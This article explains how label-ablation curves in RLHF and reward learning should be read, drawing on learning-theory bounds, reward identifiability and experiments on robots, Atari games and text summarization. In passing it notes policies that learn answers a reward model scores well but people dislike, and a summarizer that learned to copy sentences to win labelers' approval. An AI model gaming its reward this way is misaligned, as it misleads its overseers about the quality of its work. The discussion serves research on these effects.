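# What label-ablation curves show about how much human input an objective needs

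## What a label-ablation curve is and why a flat one is ambiguous

A label-ablation curve plots a machine-learning system's test score against the number of human labels used to train it, as developers reduce that number. A label is one unit of human judgement, such as a person's choice between two answers or a correct answer that a person supplies. A curve that hardly falls as labels are removed can have several causes, and the curve alone is not enough to distinguish them. Some language-model researchers read such a curve as evidence that the objective, meaning the behaviour or standard the labels exist to convey, needs little human input.

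### How human judgements train a model

Developers first pretrain a language model, which means training a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The pretrained network holds a lot of information but is poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention a governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives the name and the dates in office and stops. Developers call this further training post-training, and it includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

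The standard RLHF recipe dates from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. Developers first train the pretrained model on example answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing it. They then collect comparisons, in which an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Picking is far easier than writing a good answer from scratch, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, but a comparison provides little information. An annotator may use an eight-point scale to rate how much better one answer is, but training often reduces that rating to a win or a loss. The winning answer only has to be better than the other one, so both can be wrong.

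Developers next fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a language model adapted to output a single number, r, for any answer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(annotator picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 percent. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The reward model then stands in for the annotators. The policy, the model being trained, writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters towards answers that score well. Developers have to restrain this last step because the policy can learn to give answers that score well but that people would not like.

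One variant, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. In mathematics and other fields where a program can check the result, developers often reward the policy for reaching a known correct answer, and if a person supplied that answer, it is the label.

The policy can get feedback many more times than there are labels, since a reward model fitted to 1,000 comparisons can score a million answers. The labels act on a starting model, which is the model before the labels under study are used. The starting model already favours some answers over others, and these leanings are its prior.

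### The curve and its uses

Ablation is a word from biology, where experimenters remove part of an organism to learn what the part did. In machine learning it means removing a component of a system and measuring the loss. A label ablation thins out the labels by degrees, which makes the result a kind of learning curve. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define a learning curve as expected performance on unseen data, as a function of the number of training examples. Adapted to labels, the definition reads:

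S(n) = E[ score on test B of the system A(M, Dₙ) ]

Here n is the label budget, Dₙ is a set of n labels from some source D, M is the starting model, A is the training method, and E is an average over many draws of the n labels. The average matters most when n is small, because one set of 100 labels can by chance give much better results than another.

Experimenters should vary only n, but this is hard to do. Viering and Loog warn that the best training settings can depend strongly on n, so reusing settings tuned at 10,000 labels may understate what 100 labels can do. Changing n can also change other properties of the data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) covers budgets from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a large reward model supplying the judgements in place of people. It keeps 300 comparisons per prompt throughout, so the smallest budget covers two prompts and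 the largest a thousand. The curve therefore reflects the variety of prompts as well as the number of labels.

These curves are most often used for budgeting. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, put human annotation at $0.50 to $1 per example, three to five orders of magnitude above the computing cost of training on it. A team that can extrapolate its curve can judge when to stop paying for labels. If another 9,000 labels don't improve results on a test that measures what the team cares about, the team can stop buying them without knowing why the curve is flat.

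A more ambitious use of these curves is to argue about the objective itself. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write grading criteria. The average score was 85.6 with 1,000 training examples and 86.0 with 12,000, and they concluded that the task was "highly learnable and data-efficient". *RLTHF* (2025) reports 89.6 percent accuracy at predicting preferences with people annotating only 6 percent of a dataset and a language model providing the initial labels. Such results are useful for engineering, but the fact that few labels were enough in these cases doesn't establish that there was little to convey.

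### An invented example

In a hypothetical experiment, a team trains three copies of the same model on 10,000, 1,000 and 100 human comparisons respectively. The team then tests each copy on pairs of answers, where it has to pick the one a human annotator preferred. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the three copies score 71, 71 and 70 percent. Cutting the human input a hundredfold lowered the score by only one point, which may be noise, since the standard error on each score is about 1.4 points if the test has 1,000 items.

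The target may be simple. Suppose annotators follow one rule, such as preferring the answer that addresses the question, but apply it carelessly, so their choices match it 71 percent of the time. A system that has learned the rule perfectly will score 71 against those choices. If 100 comparisons are enough to learn the rule almost exactly, the 100-label system scores 70, and the other 9,900 labels can add at most one point.

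The same numbers would appear if the information had arrived by another route. Suppose the starting model already picks the preferred answer 70 percent of the time before it sees any comparisons, because its pretraining text was full of people praising good answers and complaining about bad ones. The labels then add at most one percentage point. The objective could still be arbitrarily complex, since the human input that specifies it is in the pretraining data and is not counted in the label budget. This is leakage, in the broad sense of information about the objective that reaches the system by a route other than the counted labels. Contamination is a cruder form, in which the test items or their answers were in the pretraining data.

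A helpful prior can flatten a curve a great deal. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared models that learned to predict Python code from scratch with models first trained on ordinary text. It measured the benefit of the text as the amount of extra Python that would have helped as much. When Python was scarce, that amount grew only as the 0.18 power of the Python supplied, so cutting the Python a hundredfold would reduce it by a factor of about 2.3. The experiment involved next-token prediction and no human judgements, so the exponent does not carry over to preference labels, but the mechanism could well be the same.

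A curve can also be flat because of benchmark insensitivity, where the systems differ on the objective but the test doesn't give them different scores. Suppose that in 42 percent of the items one answer is obviously broken, such as being cut off mid-sentence, and that in the other 58 percent the two answers are so alike that the annotator's choice was random. A system that spots every broken answer would score 71 percent, with 42 points from those items and 29 from luck on the rest. A system that spots the broken answer in only 40 percent of all items, and guesses on the other 60 percent, would score 70. The 10,000-label system might be far better at telling a true answer from a plausible false one, but its score wouldn't reflect that if the test had no such pairs.

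Nothing prevents all of this from happening at once. A target can be fairly simple, partly familiar from pretraining and badly tested.

The invented results also omit the score with no informative labels. The team could measure it by testing the starting model without further training, or by running a zero-information control, which trains the model on constant or random labels that carry no information about the objective. The two scores can differ because training on uninformative labels can still change a model. Without either, nobody can tell whether the first 100 labels raised the score by 20 points or by none. This baseline is easy to omit because Viering and Loog recommend considering logarithmic axes for these graphs, and a logarithmic axis cannot show zero.

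### Flat at what height, and over what range

*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a large database of learning curves on tabular data, rescales the curves to run from 0 to 1 and defines a curve as flat if its highest and lowest points differ by less than 0.05. This rule is workable, but it ignores the curve's height, which greatly affects what a flat curve can mean.

A curve can be flat because it is near the ceiling. Yan and colleagues describe datasets so easy that the curves had "already converged at the first anchor", meaning the smallest training set in the series. Such a curve cannot show how much less data would have been enough. The ceiling is also hard to locate, because with noisy human labels it can be far below 100. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) cites agreement of about 63 percent between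 annotators on HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic, and treats that figure as roughly the highest score a system could get. The true limit depends on why annotators disagree. If each annotator independently picks the better answer with the same probability, 63 percent agreement implies that a perfect system would score about 75 against any one of them. So the invented score of 71 might be close to the ceiling or well below it.

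A flat curve near chance shows that none of the label budgets worked, and gives no reason to think that few labels are enough. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) describes a "small data region" at the left of many learning curves, where models do no better than guessing. Its image classifiers, which had 1,000 categories to choose from, stayed in that region until they had roughly 25 images per category. Poor training settings can also keep a model at guessing level when it has plenty of data. If a graph doesn't mark chance, a reader could mistake this kind of flat curve for evidence that few labels are enough.

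Many curves are flat over only part of their range. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), models trained on one set of human helpfulness comparisons stay close to their untrained score up to a budget of $1,000, about 770 examples, and become competitive with models trained on machine-made data only at $13,000. If the experiment had stopped at $1,000, the curve would have looked flat. Measuring too few points can also hide changes within the range. On summarization, one model in the same paper won 41 percent of its match-ups before training, 20 percent after 230 human-labelled examples and 42 percent after 6,000, so measuring only the first and last points would have missed the drop. Wang and colleagues found their curves noisy below 5,000 examples and left that region out of their scaling analysis. In the tabular data of Yan and colleagues, about 14 percent of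 curves either got worse somewhere with more data or broke the usual pattern of diminishing returns, and a few improved suddenly. Similar scores at three points between 100 and 10,000 labels are therefore weak evidence about what happens at 10 labels or a million.

### The curve describes a whole package

The formula for S(n) includes the starting model, the labels, the training method and the test, but not the objective. The objective affects S(n) only through the labels people gave and the test somebody chose. The curve's shape therefore depends on all four inputs together, and any of them can make it flat while the objective stays the same.

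A label-ablation curve can flatten because the model is too small. In the speech-recognition experiments of *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million at around 860, while one with 87 million stayed close to the general trend up to larger datasets. The smaller networks stopped improving because they had run out of capacity, not because the task was simple.

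Low-quality labels can also flatten the curve. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to the training data did not improve on the starting model. With curated pairs, the score kept rising as more were added. A team with only the uncurated pairs would have seen a plateau and might have attributed it to the objective.

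Even the scoring rule changes the slope. The 2017 experiments scored image classifiers on whether the network's best guess was right and on whether the right category was among its best five. For the same pictures and categories, the fitted exponents imply that ten times as much data cut the error roughly in half under the first rule and by two thirds under the second.

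## Theory: how many labels a target needs

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. After n comparisons there are at most 2^n possible records of which answers won. A training method that always turns the same record into the same model can therefore produce at most 2^n different models. To be able to reach any of 2^20 targets, about a million, a team needs at least 20 comparisons. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a similar lower bound of log₂(K!) comparisons for ranking K items. Ten answers have 3,628,800 possible orders, so no method can guarantee finding the right one with fewer than 22 comparisons.

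The same counting also puts an upper limit on what the labels had to convey. If 100 comparisons take a starting model to its target, the target is one of at most 2^100 models that this starting model, training method and set of 100 answer pairs could have produced, so 100 bits are enough to pick it out. This limit does not apply to the target's total complexity.

### How many random labels are enough

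Twenty comparisons suffice for a million targets only if each one rules out half of the candidates that remain. Learning theory gives a count for the more ordinary case in which the pairs arrive at random. Let H be a finite class of rules, each of which names a winner for every pair of answers. One of the rules is the target, and annotators follow it without mistakes. The learner returns any rule that agrees with all n labels. A rule's error is the share of new pairs, from the same source as the training pairs, on which it names the wrong winner. The returned rule has error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of labels is at least

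n = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The proof starts with a rule whose error is above ε. It agrees with one random label with probability below 1 − ε, and with n of them with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| such rules, and the chance that at least one of several events occurs is no more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). So the chance that any of these rules agrees with all n labels is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the formula.

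With ε and δ both at 0.05, a class of 2^20 rules needs about 338 labels and a class of 2^1000 needs about 13,923. Each doubling of the class adds about 14 labels, even though it gives the learner only one more bit to find out, because most random labels are uninformative late in learning. If two rules disagree on 5 percent of pairs, the learner needs 20 random pairs on average to find one that separates them.

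### Replacing the size of the class with a prior

The first formula treats all the rules alike, but a pretrained model favours some over others. Let P(h) be a weight on each rule h, with the weights summing to 1. Langford, in *Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives each rule its own share of the permitted failure probability, δP(h), instead of an equal share δ/|H|. A rule whose error is above some level e fits all n labels with probability at most e^(−en) (the base of the power being the constant 2.718). Setting this equal to δP(h) gives

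e = (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n

The shares sum to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every rule that fits all the labels has error no higher than its own e. Solving for the number of labels that brings this down to ε gives

n = (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here h can be the target itself, provided the learner always returns the highest-prior rule that fits the labels. The target fits every label, so the returned rule has at least as much prior weight as the target, and its guarantee is at least as good.

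This formula does not include the size of the class. At the same ε and δ, a target with prior probability 1/8 needs about 102 labels, whether the class has ten members or infinitely many. With equal priors of 1/|H|, the formula reduces to the first one, and a target with prior probability 2^−1000 needs 13,923 labels.

Someone has to fix the prior weights before seeing the labels, but McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, stresses that guarantees of this type hold whether or not the prior is true. A bad prior raises the number of labels needed without invalidating the bound.

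A target that needs few labels is therefore simple relative to the starting model's prior. The same target could need 102 labels with one starting model and 13,923 with another. Some researchers try to measure this relative complexity directly and call it conditional task complexity.

In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested something quite close to this theory. They used 13 hidden rules that each sort inputs, such as strings of 100 digits, into two classes. For each rule, GPT-5-Thinking, a pretrained model from OpenAI, wrote up to five candidate programs based on 100 labelled examples, and the researchers used another 100 to select the best program. When the model could run code, this procedure scored 100 percent on new inputs for 10 of the 13 rules. One of those 10 was the parity of ten hidden positions in a string of 100 bits, and there are about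 17 trillion ways to choose the positions. A small network trained from scratch on 100,000 examples of the same rule fitted all of them but scored only 51 percent on new ones.

The prior seems to account for some of the successes. The procedure scored 100 percent when the rule was whether a number is prime, but 80.6 percent when the rule was whether the number plus 47 is prime, although the second program is only a few characters longer. According to the formula, specifying an arbitrary shift between 0 and 99 should take up to 92 extra labels. The comparison is a small version of an arbitrary-target control, which is a training run towards a target of similar complexity that the prior does not favour. The evidence is weak because it comes from only one pair of rules.

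The bounds assume a learner that can find a fitting rule, however long the search takes. But in the experiment, GPT-5-Thinking recovered only one of the 13 rules from the same number of labels when it could not run code. Singhal and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified form of gradient training (the usual way to train a neural network), the number of examples needed to learn parity grows with the square root of the number of candidate rules. With exhaustive search, it grows only with the logarithm. A curve that stays flat near chance may therefore mean that the learner cannot use the labels it has.

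### Sufficient counts, noisy labels and chosen questions

These numbers of labels all suffice, but a target can need far fewer. If the target's prior of 1/8 is the highest of any rule's, a learner that starts with the highest-prior rule is right before it sees any labels. Its label-ablation curve is flat down to zero labels, even though the formula still gives 102.

For parity with 17 trillion candidate rules, the first formula gives 670 labels. But two different parity rules disagree on half of all random bit strings, so each label eliminates about half of the wrong candidates, and 49 labels identify the rule with 95 percent probability. Langford proves that the bound with a prior is almost exactly right for some other learning problems, so nobody can improve it in general without knowing more about the problem. The formulas therefore can't be used to estimate the prior from the number of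 labels a target needs. A target that needs 50 labels at ε = 0.05 could have a prior of one half or one in 17 trillion.

Label noise pushes the other way. When annotators make mistakes, usually no rule fits every label, and Langford's version for this case is

error on new pairs ≤ error on training pairs + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

To bring the last term down to 0.05, the learner needs ten times as many labels as before, or about 1,016 for a target with prior 1/8. Noise also reduces the information in each label. In the invented experiment with the careless annotators, whose choices matched a simple rule 71 percent of the time, each comparison carries at most 0.13 bits if the mistakes are random. The 100-label system could therefore have learned only about 13 bits from its labels, enough to pick one rule out of roughly 9,000. If it did learn the rule, the starting model and the training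 method must have already narrowed the candidates to about that number.

Choosing which pairs to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and someone drawing pairs at random would need about 198 draws on average to see every pair. Someone who instead inserts each answer into a sorted list, comparing it first with the middle item, needs at most 25 comparisons. According to *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, such strategies require immediate answers, one question at a time, and judgements that are reliable and free of cycles. For noisy preferences, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives an algorithm that selects informative pairs, and proves that under certain conditions the main term in the algorithm's label count is within a constant factor of the minimum.

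In simulations, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) tested four ways of allocating a fixed number of comparisons. The obvious method, concentrating on the answers the model already gives most often, was ineffective when the model strongly favoured a few answers and the differences in reward were weak. Choosing pairs for how informative they were produced much better policies. A hundred labels on well-chosen pairs and a hundred on random pairs are therefore different amounts of input, and one curve may be flatter than another only because its pairs were better chosen.

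### Simple in which language?

People who call a target simple often mean that it has a short description. The theory can include this kind of simplicity if the prior is set to roughly 2^−K(h), where K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces h. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) uses this prior, which is called the universal prior. Under the second formula, each bit of program length adds about 14 labels at ε = 0.05.

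K(h) depends on the programming language. Anyone can design a language in which a one-character program produces a chosen rule, even one that looks intricate in Python. Only a limited number of rules can have short programs in any one language, but the mathematics doesn't determine which rules those should be. Between two general-purpose languages, K(h) differs by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That constant can be arbitrarily large. A constant of 1,000 bits would amount to nearly 14,000 labels, more than the largest budget in the invented experiment.

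The bound holds for any language chosen before seeing the labels, but it gives no reason to expect the rules people care about to be short in that language. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) discusses the dispute over whether learning theory can justify a preference for simplicity at all. In label-ablation experiments, the starting model's pretraining and architecture effectively determine the language. A target that is short in one model's language could be very long in another's, so a claim that an objective is simple is incomplete unless it specifies the model.

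### What no number of labels can settle

In the cases so far, enough labels would eventually identify the target, or something very close to it. But some targets differ in ways that no number of labels can reveal. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, only the gap r(A) − r(B) affects an annotator's choice, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt has no effect on the labels. This ambiguity is harmless if the score is only used to find the best answer to each prompt.

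Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the ambiguities for tasks with many steps. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the return is the sum of these numbers over a whole course of behaviour, with later steps discounted by a factor γ. They group all the reward functions that would generate the same data, even if the data were unlimited. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every function in the group leads to the same result.

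One of these ambiguities comes from potential shaping, which assigns each situation s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a complete course of behaviour, the additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting point. If all starting points have the same Φ, every return shifts by the same amount, so comparing complete courses cannot reveal the change. The best policy also stays the same, so this ambiguity doesn't matter to a developer who wants only that policy.

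Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. An annotator who picks A over B 88 percent of the time reveals a reward gap of 2, whereas one who always picks the better option reveals only the order, which is sometimes not enough to make a decision. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 10, or 0, 9 and 10. The order is the same, but an even gamble between the worst and the best is worth 5, so it beats the middle outcome in the first case and loses to it in the second. Skalse and colleagues caution that the advantage of noise depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on annotators judging each pair many times.

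The ambiguity is more serious when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to either of two places with equal probability. Rewards of 0 and 10 for the two places give the same average as rewards of 10 and 0, so an expert's demonstrations would look the same under both. If the action always leads to the first place after deployment, one reward function values it at 0 and the other at 10. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one. Comparisons of short fragments leave less ambiguity. With the assumed noise and unlimited data, they determine the reward for every step that was possible in training, but not for other steps.

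These ambiguities are just as large at 10,000 labels as at 100, so they don't explain why a label-ablation curve is flat. They do affect how reassuring a high, flat curve can be. Most of them make no difference to the best policy in the test environment, but the learned reward could fail badly in a different environment, and more labels from the same source would not help. The results also don't predict how many labels a particular target needs, since Skalse and colleagues leave the study of the information in finite datasets to future work.

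### Behaviour and preferences

Reward learning normally assumes that people are at least roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns what the person wants into what the person does. An observer who knows everything the person would do in every situation still sees only the combined result p(R), and any reward function is compatible with that behaviour, given a suitable planner.

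Someone who always chooses tea over coffee may like tea and choose what she likes best, may hate tea and reliably choose what she likes least, or may have no preferences and follow a fixed habit.

The main contribution of the paper is to show that preferring the simplest explanation, though a natural response, doesn't work. Any correct pair of planner and reward function yields the person's behaviour, so the pair cannot be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. But a short program can turn the description into a degenerate pair, such as a planner that ignores rewards and a reward of zero everywhere. The degenerate pair is therefore about as simple as any correct pair can be. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds almost no complexity, so simplicity cannot distinguish what someone wants from its opposite. The proofs assume a language in which these operations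 are short, a mild condition but another instance of the dependence on language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies. The theorem doesn't resolve the separate dispute over whether human values are complex in a sense that matters for training.

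Their remedy is to add normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that observation alone cannot supply. Standard RLHF already includes one, because the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that annotators pick the better answer more often than the worse one. If annotators instead favoured the worse answer to the same degree, the reward function −r would explain every choice exactly as well as r does. Developers rule out that possibility when they adopt the formula, before they collect any labels.

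The theorem's relevance depends on the objective, so it does not imply that RLHF must fail or that a flat curve is an illusion. The theorem is not an obstacle if the objective is to predict which answer annotators will pick, because r with the usual formula and −r with the reversed one make identical predictions. But if the objective is to learn what annotators actually want, a test scored against their choices gives both readings the same score at every label budget.

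## Experiments that vary the number of human comparisons

Modern experiments with human comparisons began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which showed better behaviour. They fitted a reward model to the answers and used it to train an agent. Every task also had a programmed reward, which they hid from the agent and used to measure its success. They also used this reward to produce synthetic comparisons, in which a computer always picks the clip with the higher reward.

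### Simulated robots and Atari games

On eight robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained directly on the programmed reward. The comparisons took three to five seconds each, or less than an hour in total. Agents trained with 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than those trained on the programmed reward, perhaps because the learned reward was higher for behaviour that usually leads to success later.

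The targets in these tasks were simple, which we can tell from their formulas without relying on a flat curve. The programmed rewards were at most quadratic functions of features such as positions and velocities, and a quadratic function of ten features has only 66 coefficients. Christiano and colleagues mention that a simpler kind of reward model would have been enough for these tasks. They list serving "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals" as a long-term aim.

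The researchers also took unusual care to keep hints about the task out of the environments. Many simulated environments end an episode when the robot falls over. If the learned reward is mostly positive, an agent collects more of it by staying upright, even if no human comparison concerned falling. The researchers therefore replaced these early endings with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid the loss of a life and the end of a game from the agent. They also blanked out the on-screen score, because the agent could have read the reward from it, and the speedometer in the driving game Enduro. Without these steps, the agent could have needed few labels partly because of hints in the environment.

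Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic comparisons matched or came close to agents trained on the programmed reward. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on synthetic comparisons improved a lot but never reached that level. A set of human comparisons was often about as useful as a synthetic set 40 percent smaller. In Q*bert, agents with human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In Enduro, human feedback beat the programmed reward because contractors gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars. The same method could therefore need very different numbers of labels from one game to the next.

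The researchers also taught three behaviours that had no programmed reward, and supplied the judgements themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, another robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a good backflip. By the counting argument, 900 comparisons can convey at most 900 bits, so the simulator's physics, the training method and the selection of clips must have narrowed the possibilities enough for 900 bits to work. Each behaviour was tested with only one number of comparisons, so these results are not label-ablation curves.

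The timing of the labels also mattered. When the researchers collected all the comparisons before training began, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a fuller sweep on nine games, using 6,800 comparisons and then a half, a quarter and a sixth as many. A computer gave most of the answers. In Hero, extra comparisons did not help agents that learned from comparisons alone. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, such agents made no progress with any number of comparisons. The researchers had picked these three games because they are hard to explore. The curves for these games are flat because learning failed, since an agent that never reaches the interesting parts of a game produces no clips worth comparing.

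Recorded demonstrations by human players helped greatly in all three games. They also helped in Q*bert, where agents with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons outperformed agents with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Demonstrations are also human input, but a graph with only comparisons on its horizontal axis would omit them.

### One paper, three explanations

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. In two style tasks, the model continued a book excerpt. Labelers, who had first studied about 50 examples from the researchers, saw four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" or the most "vividly descriptive". A choice among four carries up to two bits of information, twice the maximum for a pairwise comparison, so 5,000 of these labels can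 carry as much information as 10,000 pairwise comparisons.

The researchers then compared the finished models on 1,024 new excerpts, with three labelers voting on each. The 5,000-label model beat the 20,000-label model 48 percent of the time on sentiment and 47 percent on descriptiveness. Training on 10,000 labels gave similar results, and quality dropped only with fewer than 5,000. Each model was trained only once, so small gaps like these are hard to interpret. The first 5,000 labels clearly helped, since models trained on them beat the starting model 88 percent of the time on sentiment and 86 percent on descriptiveness.

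The starting model probably made the style tasks much easier. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier evidence that pretrained language models can learn to classify sentiment from very few examples. They also relied on a penalty for moving the policy away from the starting model to keep the text coherent and on topic. The labels had to convey only the style because the starting model supplied the rest of the objective.

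A simulated version of the sentiment task seemed to need far more labels. A classifier the researchers had trained on Amazon reviews replaced the human labelers and always picked the continuation it scored as most positive. Training needed 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices to do nearly as well as training directly on the classifier's score. Noise cannot explain the difference, because the simulated choices had none and the human labels were very noisy. The researchers agreed with the paid labelers on only 38 percent of the four-way sentiment choices, where guessing would give 25 percent.

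Several other differences might explain it. The simulated experiment used a model with 124 million parameters, about a sixth of the size. The classifier's scores may also be a more complex target than most people's idea of happy text. And the researchers measured success on the classifier's own scale, which can register a small shortfall that a 48 to 52 vote between two models might hide. The experiments changed all of these at once, so they don't show which was responsible.

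Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation models on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels, using Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and news articles (CNN/Daily Mail). The table gives the share of contests in which labelers preferred the 60,000-label model's summary.

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000-label model | 40% | 62% |
| 15,000-label model | 79% | 47% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
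| Human-written summary | 96% | 84% |

On Reddit posts, the 60,000-label model lost to the 30,000-label model but easily beat the 15,000-label one. On news articles, the results were reversed. An automatic score based on word overlap with the human-written summaries showed a clearer trend for Reddit, rising from 10.1 to 11.0 and then 11.2. The news score went from 29.6 to 27.0 and then 28.7, although the researchers report significant returns to data on both datasets. They warn that training runs varied considerably and that repeating runs with human labelers was expensive.

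Labelers nearly always preferred the 60,000-label model's output to a summary written by a person, but more often than not they preferred the first three sentences of the text to either. This was because the model had learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the text 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent on news. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and it is quick to check for. The researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate for this model, against 6 of 30 for the starting model. They had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not tell them to penalise copying. They concluded that the labelers' evaluations did not match the notion of quality they had wanted the model to learn.

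All three explanations for a flat curve are therefore plausible in this one experiment. The labels may have conveyed a simple target, roughly "prefer copied sentences", even though what makes a summary good is more complicated. The prior may also have contributed. The trained model copied selectively and usually skipped openings such as "hi" or "hello", but the starting model skipped them too, so the trained model may not have learned this from the labels. The test could also have missed real differences in quality, because the labelers who judged the finished models had the same instructions as those who labeled the training data. A model that wrote accurate summaries in its own words could have lost to one that copied.

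### Data curves for reward models

A year later, many of the same researchers studied Reddit summaries again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their work throughout. Labelers now agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, slightly more than researchers agreed with each other.

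They then trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percent, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8 percent. At that rate, cutting the labels to an eighth would lower accuracy by only a little over 3 percent. On many graphs, accuracy plotted against the number of labels would look almost flat, even though more labels kept improving it.

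Part of the reason may be that accuracy had little room to rise. On news summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers 66.5 percent of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 66.9 percent of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits. When the edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time. A reward model can therefore agree with labelers on ordinary comparisons almost as often as they agree with each other and still be strongly biased towards longer summaries.

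Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested smaller numbers of comparisons in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model labelled up to 90,000 training comparisons for smaller reward models, in place of people. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. To check whether the runs with few comparisons had been too short, the researchers trained on the same comparisons four times instead of once. This made no difference, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

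A sweep from 200 to 2,000 labels in this set-up would have given a flat curve, even though more labels were worth having. The threshold is not a general constant, since 700 comparisons were plenty for the robots. Gao and colleagues were surprised that the threshold was not much lower for larger reward models. This contradicted some of their other internal findings, and they suggest it may be specific to this set-up.

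They could not find an equally simple formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the 2026 sweep with labels from a large reward model, proposes one for the highest true reward that a policy reaches when it picks the best of many answers according to a reward model trained on those labels. This peak rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The formula fitted the results better than linear or square-root growth, but barely better than a logarithm.

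The theory behind the formula is quite simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Suppose the true reward of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy can do no better than choose the best answer that it has evidence about, and the best of many draws is only moderately better than the best of a few. If every answer suits every prompt, the gain over an average answer is at most

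σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M))

This comes to 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 4.9σ for 100,000. A hundred times as many labels raise the limit by about a quarter.

A flattening curve therefore doesn't show that an objective is simple. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* models a target that is about as complex as it could be, because each answer's reward is unrelated to every other's and no short rule describes them all. The curve flattens anyway, because the highest of many random draws rises slowly as the number of draws increases. Real rewards are more regular than this, but a curve that plots the quality of the best answer can still be expected to flatten whether or not the objective is simple.

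### Which tests rise with data

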